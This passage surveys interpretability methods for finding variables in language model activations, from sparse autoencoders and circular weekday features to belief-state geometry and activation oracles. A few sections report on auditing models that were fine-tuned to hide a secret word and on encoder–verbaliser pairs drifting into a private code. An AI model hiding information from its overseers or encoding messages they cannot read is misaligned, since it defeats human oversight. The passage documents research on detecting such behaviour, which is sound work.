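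Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary, with one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where this is true, minus the average on all sentences. They then approximated each activation as

$$\hat{a} = \bar{a} + u_{\text{single name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the overall average. To change Mary to Mike in the model's internal representation, one subtracts Mary's vector and adds Mike's.

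The supervised dictionary provides a standard for judging a sparse autoencoder. The researchers can replace activations with either dictionary's reconstruction and measure how much of the model's preference for the right name remains. They can also edit one variable and check the effect on the answer. This test is fairer than matching features one by one with human labels, because an autoencoder can do well without using the same vectors as the supervised dictionary. With some newer types of autoencoder, trained on sentences from the task, the researchers could edit the variables about as well as with the supervised dictionary.

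This result is better for autoencoders than most comparisons with probes, but it covers one narrow task, and the researchers had to know the variables in advance. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of variables was crucial to the approximation, and that a different, more flexible set produced nearly the same vectors in another form. A supervised dictionary's success therefore does not prove that its labels are the only correct ones.

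### What activates a feature and what it changes

Researchers usually name a feature after the inputs that activate it. They may then expect it to have a matching effect on the output. For example, they may expect a feature for France to make the model more likely to mention France. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested how regular such effects are. They removed the same feature on many inputs to Gemma 2 and recorded how the model's scores for every next token changed.

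Some of the features studied were involved in recalling the country a city is in. Others were active in tasks where the answer depended on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of random words and copying the word that followed it. The second group clearly affected the model's performance. In one task, removing nine of these features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were active about as often and as strongly left it at 93.6% on average.

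Yet few features had a consistent effect. Hoang and colleagues made 239 feature selections, including repeats, across the prompt-based tasks and three types of autoencoder. Only three of these selections had effects that pointed in a single direction, while 74 had diffuse effects and 159 fitted none of the patterns they had defined. Of the 10,632 country features with enough data to analyse, 25 had a single consistent direction. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the autoencoder, had effects limited to a few directions.

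A feature can be a real variable of the model even if its effect on the output varies between inputs. A feature that helps the model copy a word, for example, should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Similarly, in Othello, changing a disc from "theirs" to "mine" makes different moves legal depending on the rest of the board. World-state variables will often behave this way, so a good causal test should predict the effect separately for each input. The Othello researchers did this when they compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Hoang and colleagues studied only one layer of one model, but their results make it hard to defend a test that requires the same change in output every time.

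### What passing a check shows

If a feature reappears with several random seeds, it is not an accident of one starting point. This is useful evidence, but it does not validate the feature's meaning, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out. A feature for a common word could reappear every time, even in a random network.

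Researchers can address that concern by comparing the trained network with an untrained one, as long as they compare the particular feature and not the dictionary's average score. The *en passant* feature in chess passes this test easily because its best match in the untrained network was very poor. Passing shows that training produced the feature, but the network might still not use it.

Causal tests come closest to showing use. They need some care, because replacing an activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction also removes whatever the reconstruction missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the part that belongs to the feature:

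$$h' = h + D(z' - z)$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $D$ holds the feature directions, and $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit. Removing other features of similar strength, as Hoang and colleagues did, shows whether the effect is specific to the edited feature.

Even a clean edit can mislead. The survey describes a counterexample from earlier work led by Makelov, and a simple version needs only two numbers. Suppose the first is 1 when a statement is true and −1 when it is false, but no later layer reads it. The second is always 0, although later layers would change the answer if it became 1. The network normally computes its answer by some other route. Now a researcher edits along the direction $(1, 1)$, which does distinguish true statements from false ones. To make a false statement look true along this direction, they add (1, 1) to its activation:

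$$(-1,\ 0) + (1,\ 1) = (0,\ 1)$$

The second number is now 1 and the answer changes as predicted, but only because the edit opened a route that the network never uses. A warning sign is that the second number does not vary on ordinary inputs. The opposite error can occur when a network stores a variable in two places, because removing one copy may change nothing even though the network uses both.

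A candidate feature is well supported if it reappears across seeds, has no match in an untrained network, and causes the predicted changes on many different inputs. These checks cover different errors, so none can replace the others.

### Why a missing feature is weak evidence

Researchers can measure how often a dictionary misses a variable by creating artificial activations from known variables. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

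When every variable was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which limits the number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, recovered only three of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some variables were far more common than others, which is more realistic, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common variables. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so explained variance did not show that TopK had recovered far more variables.

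Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a network tracks a certain variable, and that a dictionary would contain a recognisable feature for it 8% of the time if it did. If they search the dictionary and find nothing, the probability that the network tracks the variable should fall only to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.92}{0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5} \approx 0.48$$

With a recovery rate of 43%, it would fall to 0.36. These recovery rates come from artificial data and may be too low for the common variables in a real network. But an unanticipated variable may well be rare, particularly if it concerns an unusual kind of failure. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that sampling more text from the relevant domain can help a dictionary learn rare concepts, but a researcher must first guess which domain is relevant.

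## What can clusters and shapes in the activations show?

A sparse autoencoder describes each activation as a sum of separate directions, but some variables may be easier to recognise from how the activations of many inputs are arranged, such as in groups, along a curve or across a triangle. Researchers looked for such patterns before sparse autoencoders were common, and several newer methods combine the two approaches.

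### Categories inside ELMo and BERT

Clustering groups nearby activations, and researchers read the members of each group to see what they have in common. In language models, the groups tend to reflect obvious differences, such as which word an activation belongs to. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) used a little supervision to find less obvious groups in ELMo and BERT, two early language models in which each word's activation depends on the rest of the sentence.

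They trained a probe on a yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase is a named entity, but made it reach its answer through 32 unnamed classes. Each class $i$ has its own weights $w_i$, and the probability of "yes" for an activation $x$ is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_i e^{w_i \cdot x}$$

If there were only three classes, with scores of 2, −1 and −3, $S$ would be 7.8, the probability would be 0.89, and the phrase would go into the first class. The labels record only whether a phrase is an entity, so they don't determine which class the probe uses. Two more terms in the training objective favour using many classes overall and placing each phrase clearly in one of them. For named entities in BERT, these terms raised the effective number of classes from 2.85 to 7.00, compared with 9.71 in the human annotation scheme. However, accuracy on the yes-or-no task fell from 96% to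 88%.

Some of the resulting classes matched familiar ones. ELMo's classes picked out people with an F1 score of 0.81, and BERT's picked out dates with 0.70. Neither model's classes separated laws, languages or events. More interestingly, some classes differed from the human scheme. Annotators distinguish cardinal numbers ("three") from ordinals ("third"), but both models' classes grouped ordinals with small cardinals, up to about seven, and kept larger numbers separate. The classes also divided the roles that phrases play in a sentence, such as who acts and who is acted on, about twice as finely as the annotators did. An ordinary probe trained on the human labels would not have shown either difference. Michael and colleagues still had to choose the broad category for the probe to subdivide, however.

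In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) fitted 2,000 "states" to the activations in BERT's last layer without using any labels. Their method assigns each word in a sentence to a state, and is trained so that a second network can use the states to rebuild the sentence and predict the next state. They then compared the states with five existing classifications, including a hierarchy of concepts that Dalvi and colleagues had obtained by clustering BERT's activations. A state counted as a match if 90% of its word occurrences fitted a tag in the classification.

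By this standard, 1,069 of the 2,000 states matched no existing classification, and they covered about 40% of all word occurrences. Three annotators examined a sample of 144 of these states and on average found 122 interpretable, mostly because the words had related meanings or followed the same grammatical pattern. But when Fu and Lapata replaced the learned states with fixed random vectors, 841 states still matched an existing classification, because the second network can compensate for poor states. They give no human ratings for the random states, so it is hard to tell how much of the interpretability of the unmatched states comes from BERT. Most of the interpretable states also represent categories of words rather than facts about the situation that a text describes.

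### Days of the week on a circle

Some variables may need more than one dimension. Suppose a network has to work out which day comes two days after Saturday. If it stored the days along a line from Monday to Sunday, it would need a special rule for going past Sunday. If it stored them around a circle, moving two days later would always be a turn of about 103 degrees.

A two-dimensional structure might still be two separate variables, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, devised a test for structures that cannot be split. They call a structure reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes divides it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are either statistically independent or form a mixture. The latitude and longitude of places might be independent, for example. In a mixture, some inputs use only $a$ while $b$ stays at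 zero, as when each breed of dog has its own direction.

A circle fails both conditions. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a horizontal position of 1, its vertical position must be 0, but if its horizontal position is 0, its vertical position is 1 or −1. The two positions therefore depend on each other, and rotating the axes doesn't help. It is not a mixture either, because no straight line passes through more than two points of a circle. Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues replaced the strict conditions with two scores:

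$$S(f) = \min I(a; b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\, P\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon \sqrt{E\left[(v \cdot f + c)^2\right]}\right)$$

The measure $S$ is the smallest mutual information between the two parts (how much one reveals about the other) over all rotations. The measure $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit inside a narrow band around a line. An irreducible structure should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

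To find candidates, the researchers grouped the features of sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions. One feature cannot represent a circle, and the sparsity penalty discourages using two at once. An autoencoder therefore tends to cover the plane of the circle with many features that point in slightly different directions, and these end up in one group. For each group, the researchers rebuilt the activations using only its features and examined the result by eye or with the two scores. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in calendar order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months. They also intervened on such circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that both models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

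Nobody had designed the method to look for days, so this is a better example of discovery than most of the autoencoder results. But the variable was familiar, and a ring of seven weekday names is easy to recognise. An equally regular pattern for a concept without a name would be much harder to interpret.

### Is the circle continuous?

Engels and colleagues also reported that the position on the weekday circle shifts with the time of day, towards the previous day for early times and the next day for late ones. If so, the points between Monday and Tuesday would be meaningful. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and steered the model along it in equal steps. When they steered in an early layer, the output changed very little near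 each day and quickly between days. Its sensitivity to small changes had a low point at each of the seven days. This pattern could arise just because the names of days are discrete words, but a weaker version remained when they excluded all weekday words from the output.

The model represented the hour almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. Stating a time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. Steering halfway to the next day barely changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure, but steering along a direction outside the circle changed it by one or two hours. In a sample of nearly 50,000 excerpts from web pages, the activations clustered at the seven days, with none in between.

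The circle therefore shows the days in the right order, but the researchers appear to have interpolated the curve between them. This also weakens the claim that the structure is irreducible. A straight line can pass through two of seven isolated points, which is enough to make the structure a mixture under the strict definition of Engels and colleagues, although the graded scores are harder to satisfy. Gupta and colleagues note that earlier work found smooth changes when steering along the same kind of curve near the end of the network. They also saw smoother changes there, but they expect late layers to represent the next word rather than the day. Other proposed curves, such as those for places, numbers and colours, need the same check before anyone treats the points in between as values of a variable.

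### Dividing the space into subspaces

Looking for circles requires some idea of what shape to expect. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, rely instead on the fact that a variable has only one value at a time. For example, if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it is not Bob. They argue that a network can safely store one variable's values in overlapping directions, because those values never occur together, but should keep different variables at right angles to each other. Each variable would then have its own subspace.

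Their method looks for these subspaces by minimising the distances between neighbouring points. Suppose a three-dimensional space represents two variables. One has three possible values, each with its own direction in the horizontal plane, and the other has two possible values along the vertical axis. The strengths vary from input to input. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the points lie on three lines. Projected onto a vertical plane that mixes the two variables, they spread over an area. Neighbouring points are much closer together on a line than over an area. If 10,000 points lie at random along a line of length 1, a typical point is about 0.00005 from its nearest neighbour. If they are scattered at random over a square with sides of length 1, that distance is about 0.005, or 100 times as much.

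The method therefore rotates the axes of the activations, groups the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation to minimise the total distance between each point and its nearest neighbour within every block. It starts with many small blocks and merges any two whose mutual information stays high.

Huang and Hahn tested this on GPT-2, using tasks for which earlier research had identified the information the model passes along. They changed one piece of information, such as the previous word, and measured how concentrated the effect was in one subspace. A score of 0 means that the effect is spread evenly, and a score near 1 means that one subspace contains nearly all of it. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best of five alternatives and 0.21 for a random rotation. In two of the five tests, however, the best alternative scored higher before any correction for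 subspace size.

This assumption also suits variables that are never sparse, such as whose turn it is in Othello, because they have only one value at a time. But researchers still have to work out what each subspace contains, and the GPT-2 test measures only how well the method isolates variables that were already known.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

In the work discussed so far, researchers started from the activations and tried to work out what their shape means. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from the training data and calculated what shape the activations should have. Their data came from hidden Markov processes. Such a process has a few states that an observer can't see. At each step it produces a token, which the observer can see, and either moves to a new state or stays in the same one,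 with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

One of their processes, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in the same state with 90% probability and moves to each of the other two with 5% probability. It then produces a token that depends on its new state. State 1 produces A with 85% probability, and B and C with 7.5% each. States 2 and 3 favour B and C respectively, with the same probabilities. For example, the probability that the process stays in state 1 and produces A is 0.9 × 0.85 = 76.5%.

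To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer has to keep a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the belief state, $\eta$. When a token $x$ arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state (row) to each state (column) and producing $x$. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ stands for a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the entries in the numerator. At the start, each state has a probability of 1/3, and the first move leaves these probabilities unchanged. If the first token is A, multiplying them by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075 gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers add up to 0.333, so the new belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The next move changes the probabilities to (0.773, 0.114, 0.114). If the next token is B, multiplying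 them by 0.075, 0.85 and 0.075 gives (0.058, 0.097, 0.009), and dividing by the total of 0.163 gives (0.355, 0.593, 0.052).

| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens, but the observer ends up with different beliefs because the more recent token counts for more.

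Three probabilities that add up to 1 can be drawn as a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Plotting the belief for every possible sequence of tokens produces an intricate fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on this data would contain the same pattern. They trained a small one, with four layers and 64 numbers in its residual stream, to predict the next token. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the weights $W$ and constants $c$ that best turn an activation $a$ into the correct belief $b$:

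$$b \approx Wa + c$$

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely. Regression can produce convincing pictures by accident, so the researchers ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, the pattern also appeared in the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the target shape but broke the pairing, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training.

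On a second process, the network kept more information than it needed to predict the next token. This process produces two random bits and then a third that depends on whether they were equal, and several of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations followed the distances between belief states ($R^2$ = 0.95) much more closely than those between next-token predictions (0.31), though only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. It makes sense for the network to distinguish belief states that share a next-token prediction, because they lead to different predictions later on.

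However, to fit $W$ and $c$, Shai and colleagues needed the correct belief for every input, which they calculated from the process that had generated the data. The map is therefore a linear probe with these beliefs as its labels. The experiment confirmed a detailed and surprising prediction, which is strong evidence that the network tracks beliefs about hidden states, but it did not discover a variable that nobody had named. Nobody knows the process that generates natural language, so the correct beliefs can't be calculated the same way. The full set of beliefs would also have far more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could only store it in compressed form.

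### Belief states in ordinary text

Two studies from 2026 move closer to real language. In the first, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a Gemma model write 400,000 short documents while steering it along one of eight unrelated directions. The hidden variable was the current direction, which had a 95% chance of staying the same at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer trained on the documents learned to track this variable. A linear map from its activations identified the current direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer that knew the whole setup and 12.5% for guessing.

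The eight states also lay on a ring in the network's activations. When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state, the averages formed a neat ring in the two directions of greatest variation. This ring might have been an artefact, because just after a switch the activations may still reflect the previous state, which is always a neighbour. Using only tokens from before the first switch removed this problem, but the ring no longer appeared in the two directions of greatest variation. A search for a circle with the states in their true order still found one, which accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages. Of the 2,520 possible orders, the true one fitted best.

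A researcher who did not know about the planted variable would have struggled with both results. The obvious ring was partly suspect, and seeing the real one required already knowing which activations belonged to which state.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief states in Gemma 2 9B without knowing the process that generated its data. Levinson grouped 16,384 autoencoder features by their directions, much as Engels and colleagues had done, and fitted a triangle or a shape with more corners to the activations of each group. Thirteen groups fitted well enough to examine further. Such a shape can arise without a belief state, for instance if each feature covers a different part of some range of contexts. Levinson therefore tested whether the position inside the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature in the group.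 Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior. All three comparison groups, made from random sets of features, failed.

With only three random groups for comparison, all three would fail about 23% of the time even if random groups passed as often as the real ones. The group with the most consistent predictive advantage had no clear interpretation, and one of its corners failed the check on whether a language model could recognise its label in new text. The group that looked most promising overall seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for "he" or "they", "I" and "you". Steering towards a chosen corner worked better for this group than for any other, with a score of 0.42, but one of the random groups reached 0.36. The "you" corner was also hardly recognisable in the text. Levinson treats the results as preliminary and notes that confirming a belief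 state would require texts whose hidden variable is known.

### Counting variables and naming them

Counting the variables a network tracks may be easier than identifying them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated data from five hidden processes, each with three dimensions, and combined their outputs into a single token. A network would need $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions to represent all combinations of the five, but only ten to represent each process separately, at two dimensions per process. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, so the network evidently kept the processes separate. This count required no labels. However, to find out which dimensions belonged to which process, the researchers varied one process at a time while holding the others fixed, which requires control over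 the generator. They write that unsupervised tools for this step still have to be developed.

Counting directions of variation overestimates the number of variables when the data lie on a curve. A circle takes up two dimensions of space, but a single angle specifies a position on it. Researchers therefore also estimate the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent ways a point can move while staying within the data. One way to do this is to count a point's neighbours within a small distance, then double the distance and count again. The number of neighbours doubles along a curve and quadruples on a surface. With $d$ variables it grows by a factor of $2^d$, so a 16-fold increase suggests four variables.

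In *Automated discovery of fundamental variables hidden in experimental data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to videos of physical systems. They trained a network to predict a video's next frames and estimated the intrinsic dimension of its internal representation. For a double pendulum, in which one swinging arm hangs from another, the estimate was 4.7. The correct number is four, because two angles and two speeds of rotation describe the motion completely. They then trained a second network to compress the representation into four variables. Two of these roughly matched the angles of the arms, but they could not match the other two to any physical quantity they tried. For a lava lamp, where nobody knows the correct number, the estimate was about eight.

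The variables were hard to name partly because different sets of variables give the same count. The sum and difference of the two angles, for example, describe the pendulum's position just as well as the angles themselves. Researchers can still use the count to check whether they have missed a variable. If they have named three and the data clearly vary in four independent ways, there is at least one more to find. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary can't show this. For a large language model, though, the count over all text would probably be very high, so the estimate is likely to be more useful for a narrow task in which most of the input stays fixed.

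## How are activations turned into plain-language descriptions?

Clusters, circles and autoencoder features come without names, so researchers must infer their meaning from examples. Activation verbalization finds and names a variable in one step by using a language model to describe an activation in ordinary words. At first, researchers used the model without further training. Later they trained it, first to answer questions about activations and then to describe them without a question.

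### Putting an activation where a message should be

A chat model can repeat or summarise a message in its prompt. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used this ability to describe activations. They ran a version of Llama 2 on a text and copied the activation at one layer and position. Then they gave the same model a second prompt, such as "Please repeat the previous message", with a placeholder where the message should have been. As the model processed this prompt, they replaced the placeholder's vector at an early layer with the copied activation, and the model's reply served as the description. The method needs no training or labels, but it assumes that different layers store information in much the same format, since the activation may come from a much later layer than the one that receives it.

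Models tend to keep writing after they have described the activation. If the reply is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may hold the whole statement or only the name of the mountain. Chen and colleagues therefore scored each word of the reply by how much the activation raised its probability:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words, activation}) - P(\text{word} \mid \text{earlier words, no activation})$$

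The words "tourist attraction" are fairly likely after "Mount Everest is a popular" even without the activation, so they would get a low score if the activation held only the name.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the idea by letting the researcher choose the second prompt, the layer that receives the activation, and even a different model to read it. One example follows how a model interprets the last word of "Alexander the Great" from layer to layer. The outputs moved from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander the Great, and nobody had to list these possibilities beforehand. On 12 tests of extracting facts, the method did better than probes on six and about as well on five.

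The reading model can also add its own knowledge. If someone inserts an activation for France into "The capital of X is" and the model answers "Paris", the activation may have contained only "France". Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that the computation after the insertion can add information, although information from the original text can reach the answer only through the activation.

Chen and colleagues also tested world-state variables, using descriptions of actions and objects from text-based games. They recovered an object's state from the activation at its last mention 60% to 80% of the time, about as well as a probe trained on 100 labelled examples. But the prompt made the model choose between two named states, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers had also supplied the variable and both its values, so the test shows little about whether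 the method can discover variables that nobody has specified.

### Training a model to answer questions

A language model is not normally trained on raw activations in place of words, so it may interpret them badly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore treats fine-tuning a model to verbalise activations as a separate method from using the model as it is. Training data for this fine-tuning is hard to find because nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions.

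In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) created data for training a model to answer questions about activations. They put an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, before a user's message and ran the target model on the whole text. A GPT model then wrote questions and answers about the instruction. The researchers knew the answers because they had written the instruction. They inserted the target model's activations into a second copy of the model and trained that copy to give the right answers.

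Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models on a wider range of tasks, in the hope that they would answer almost any question about an activation. Their oracle is a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights. Its prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation, and a question. At each placeholder, the researchers add the activation $v$ to the oracle's own vector $h$ after the first layers of processing:

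$$h' = h + \|h\| \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The formula rescales the activation $v$ to the length of $h$ before adding it to $h$. If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 10)$, then the rescaled activation is $(0, 5)$ and the sum is $h' = (3, 9)$. Activations from different layers are therefore added at a similar strength. Karvonen and colleagues added the activation instead of replacing $h$ because replacement made the vectors grow too large during training.

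They trained the oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. The first was the instruction data from Pan and colleagues. The second was seven classification tasks rewritten as yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" For the third, the oracle received activations from a stretch of ordinary text and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after it. This task needs no labels, so researchers can make as much of the data as they like. Training took 10 hours on one specialised processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. Using all three kinds of data gave the best result in 10 of 12 combinations of model and test.

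In one test, Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. They copied activations from prompts that did not contain the word and asked the oracle to name it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original model, so it was recovering information that fine-tuning had added later.

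In a harder test of whether an oracle does more than recover the input text, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave each model only a sentence with a person's name and asked the oracle to identify that person's favourite food, sport and so on from the model's activations. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, up from 5% without oracle training, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, a model from Anthropic. These scores are low, but it is unclear how much of the information the activations contained. In a similar study where researchers could train linear probes, the probes reached only 25%.

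### A question still names a variable

An oracle removes much of the work a probe requires. A researcher can ask it for the secret word instead of listing possible words and labelling activations for each. For this reason, Anthropic hopes oracles can serve as probes "on demand", according to its summary of the research.

But the researcher must already suspect that there is a secret word in order to ask about it, so the oracle supplies only the value of a variable the researcher has named. Anthropic concedes in its summary that oracles will not answer "questions that we don't know to ask", but says that sparse autoencoders could in principle reveal such things.

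Asking a vague question partly avoids this limit. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad advice, each in one field such as finance or medicine, and subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the same prompt. They gave the oracle the difference and always asked, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Another language model read the replies and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. It typically identified the field but usually didn't notice that the advice was bad. They didn't name a variable in the question, but the subtraction had already removed most of what the two models had in common. An oracle trained mainly on specific questions may not answer such a vague one well when given a single activation.

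### Concept decoders

Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, separated the description of an activation from the question. In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns each activation into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder answers questions from that list alone. The encoder resembles a TopK sparse autoencoder:

$$a' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

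Here $a$ is the activation, the rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the directions of 32,768 concepts, and TopK keeps the 16 strongest. $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns these strengths back into a vector, which goes into the decoder, a copy of the target model with a small set of added weights. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

Huang and colleagues' method differs from a sparse autoencoder mainly in its training objective. They cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The target model processed the first two pieces, the encoder compressed its activations on the second, and the decoder had to predict the third. Training therefore favoured concepts that helped predict the next piece, whether or not they accounted for much of the activation. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer multiple-choice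 questions about what the target model represents about a user. They used 78 attributes, such as employment and marital status, and kept gender and age for testing.

With enough training, the decoder did about as well on these two as one that could read the full activations. The results were poor when Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder. However, the new encoder's concepts were no easier to interpret than a sparse autoencoder's. A sparse autoencoder with 50 active features overtook the new encoder on interpretability once both had trained on more than about 36 million tokens.

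Researchers can read the list of active concepts without asking a question, so the method could surface an unanticipated variable. But the concepts' descriptions may not make that variable obvious, which is also a problem with sparse autoencoders. In one example, the target model had information suggesting that the user was male, and the relevant concepts had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". The decoder had a question about gender to guide it, but a person reading the list without that question might well have missed the connection.

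### The natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA describes each activation in text and then rebuilds the activation from that description. It does not need a preset question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares it to a sparse autoencoder in which ordinary English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to name the entries afterwards. However, accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that every claim in the text is true.

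An NLA consists of two language models, both based on the target model:

- The activation verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation in place of one token. It writes four or five short passages, and the whole description stays under about 500 tokens.
- The activation reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (with an added constant) turns its vector at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

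The reconstructor sees neither the activation nor the original text. Training minimises the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and the reconstruction:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\right], \qquad z \sim \text{AV}(h)$$

where $z$ is the description, AV the verbalizer and AR the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

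$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\left[\|h - \bar{h}\|^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, the researchers scale every activation to length 1. If the average activation then has length 0.6, the denominator is $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$, and an average squared error of 0.16 gives an FVE of 0.75.

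This objective doesn't require readable English. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy out the original text for the reconstructor to process again. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while their FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a "warm start", in which both models learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude summarize each one by listing the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation at the cut-off point, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

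From then on, training needs no summaries. In each step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the activations from the descriptions. The verbalizer is harder to train because it samples its words, and the reconstruction error can't be differentiated through that sampling. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train it with reinforcement learning, using the negative squared error as the reward. For the open models, they sample several descriptions of the same activation and compare their errors. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.18, the third is better than average, so training makes the verbalizer more likely to write text like it and less likely to write text like the first. A penalty also limits how far the verbalizer's choice of words can drift.

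Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The finished NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 processors.

The warm start makes discovery harder. Claude Opus 4.5 had read the text but not the activation, so its summaries were guesses at what a model would represent. The prompt from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggested types of feature to consider, and most of these concerned the text itself, such as its grammar, style and genre, rather than the situation behind it. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases and note that the style of the summaries persists through later training. Reinforcement learning can reward a description for including something that no summary would have mentioned, but only if the verbalizer first produces it by chance.

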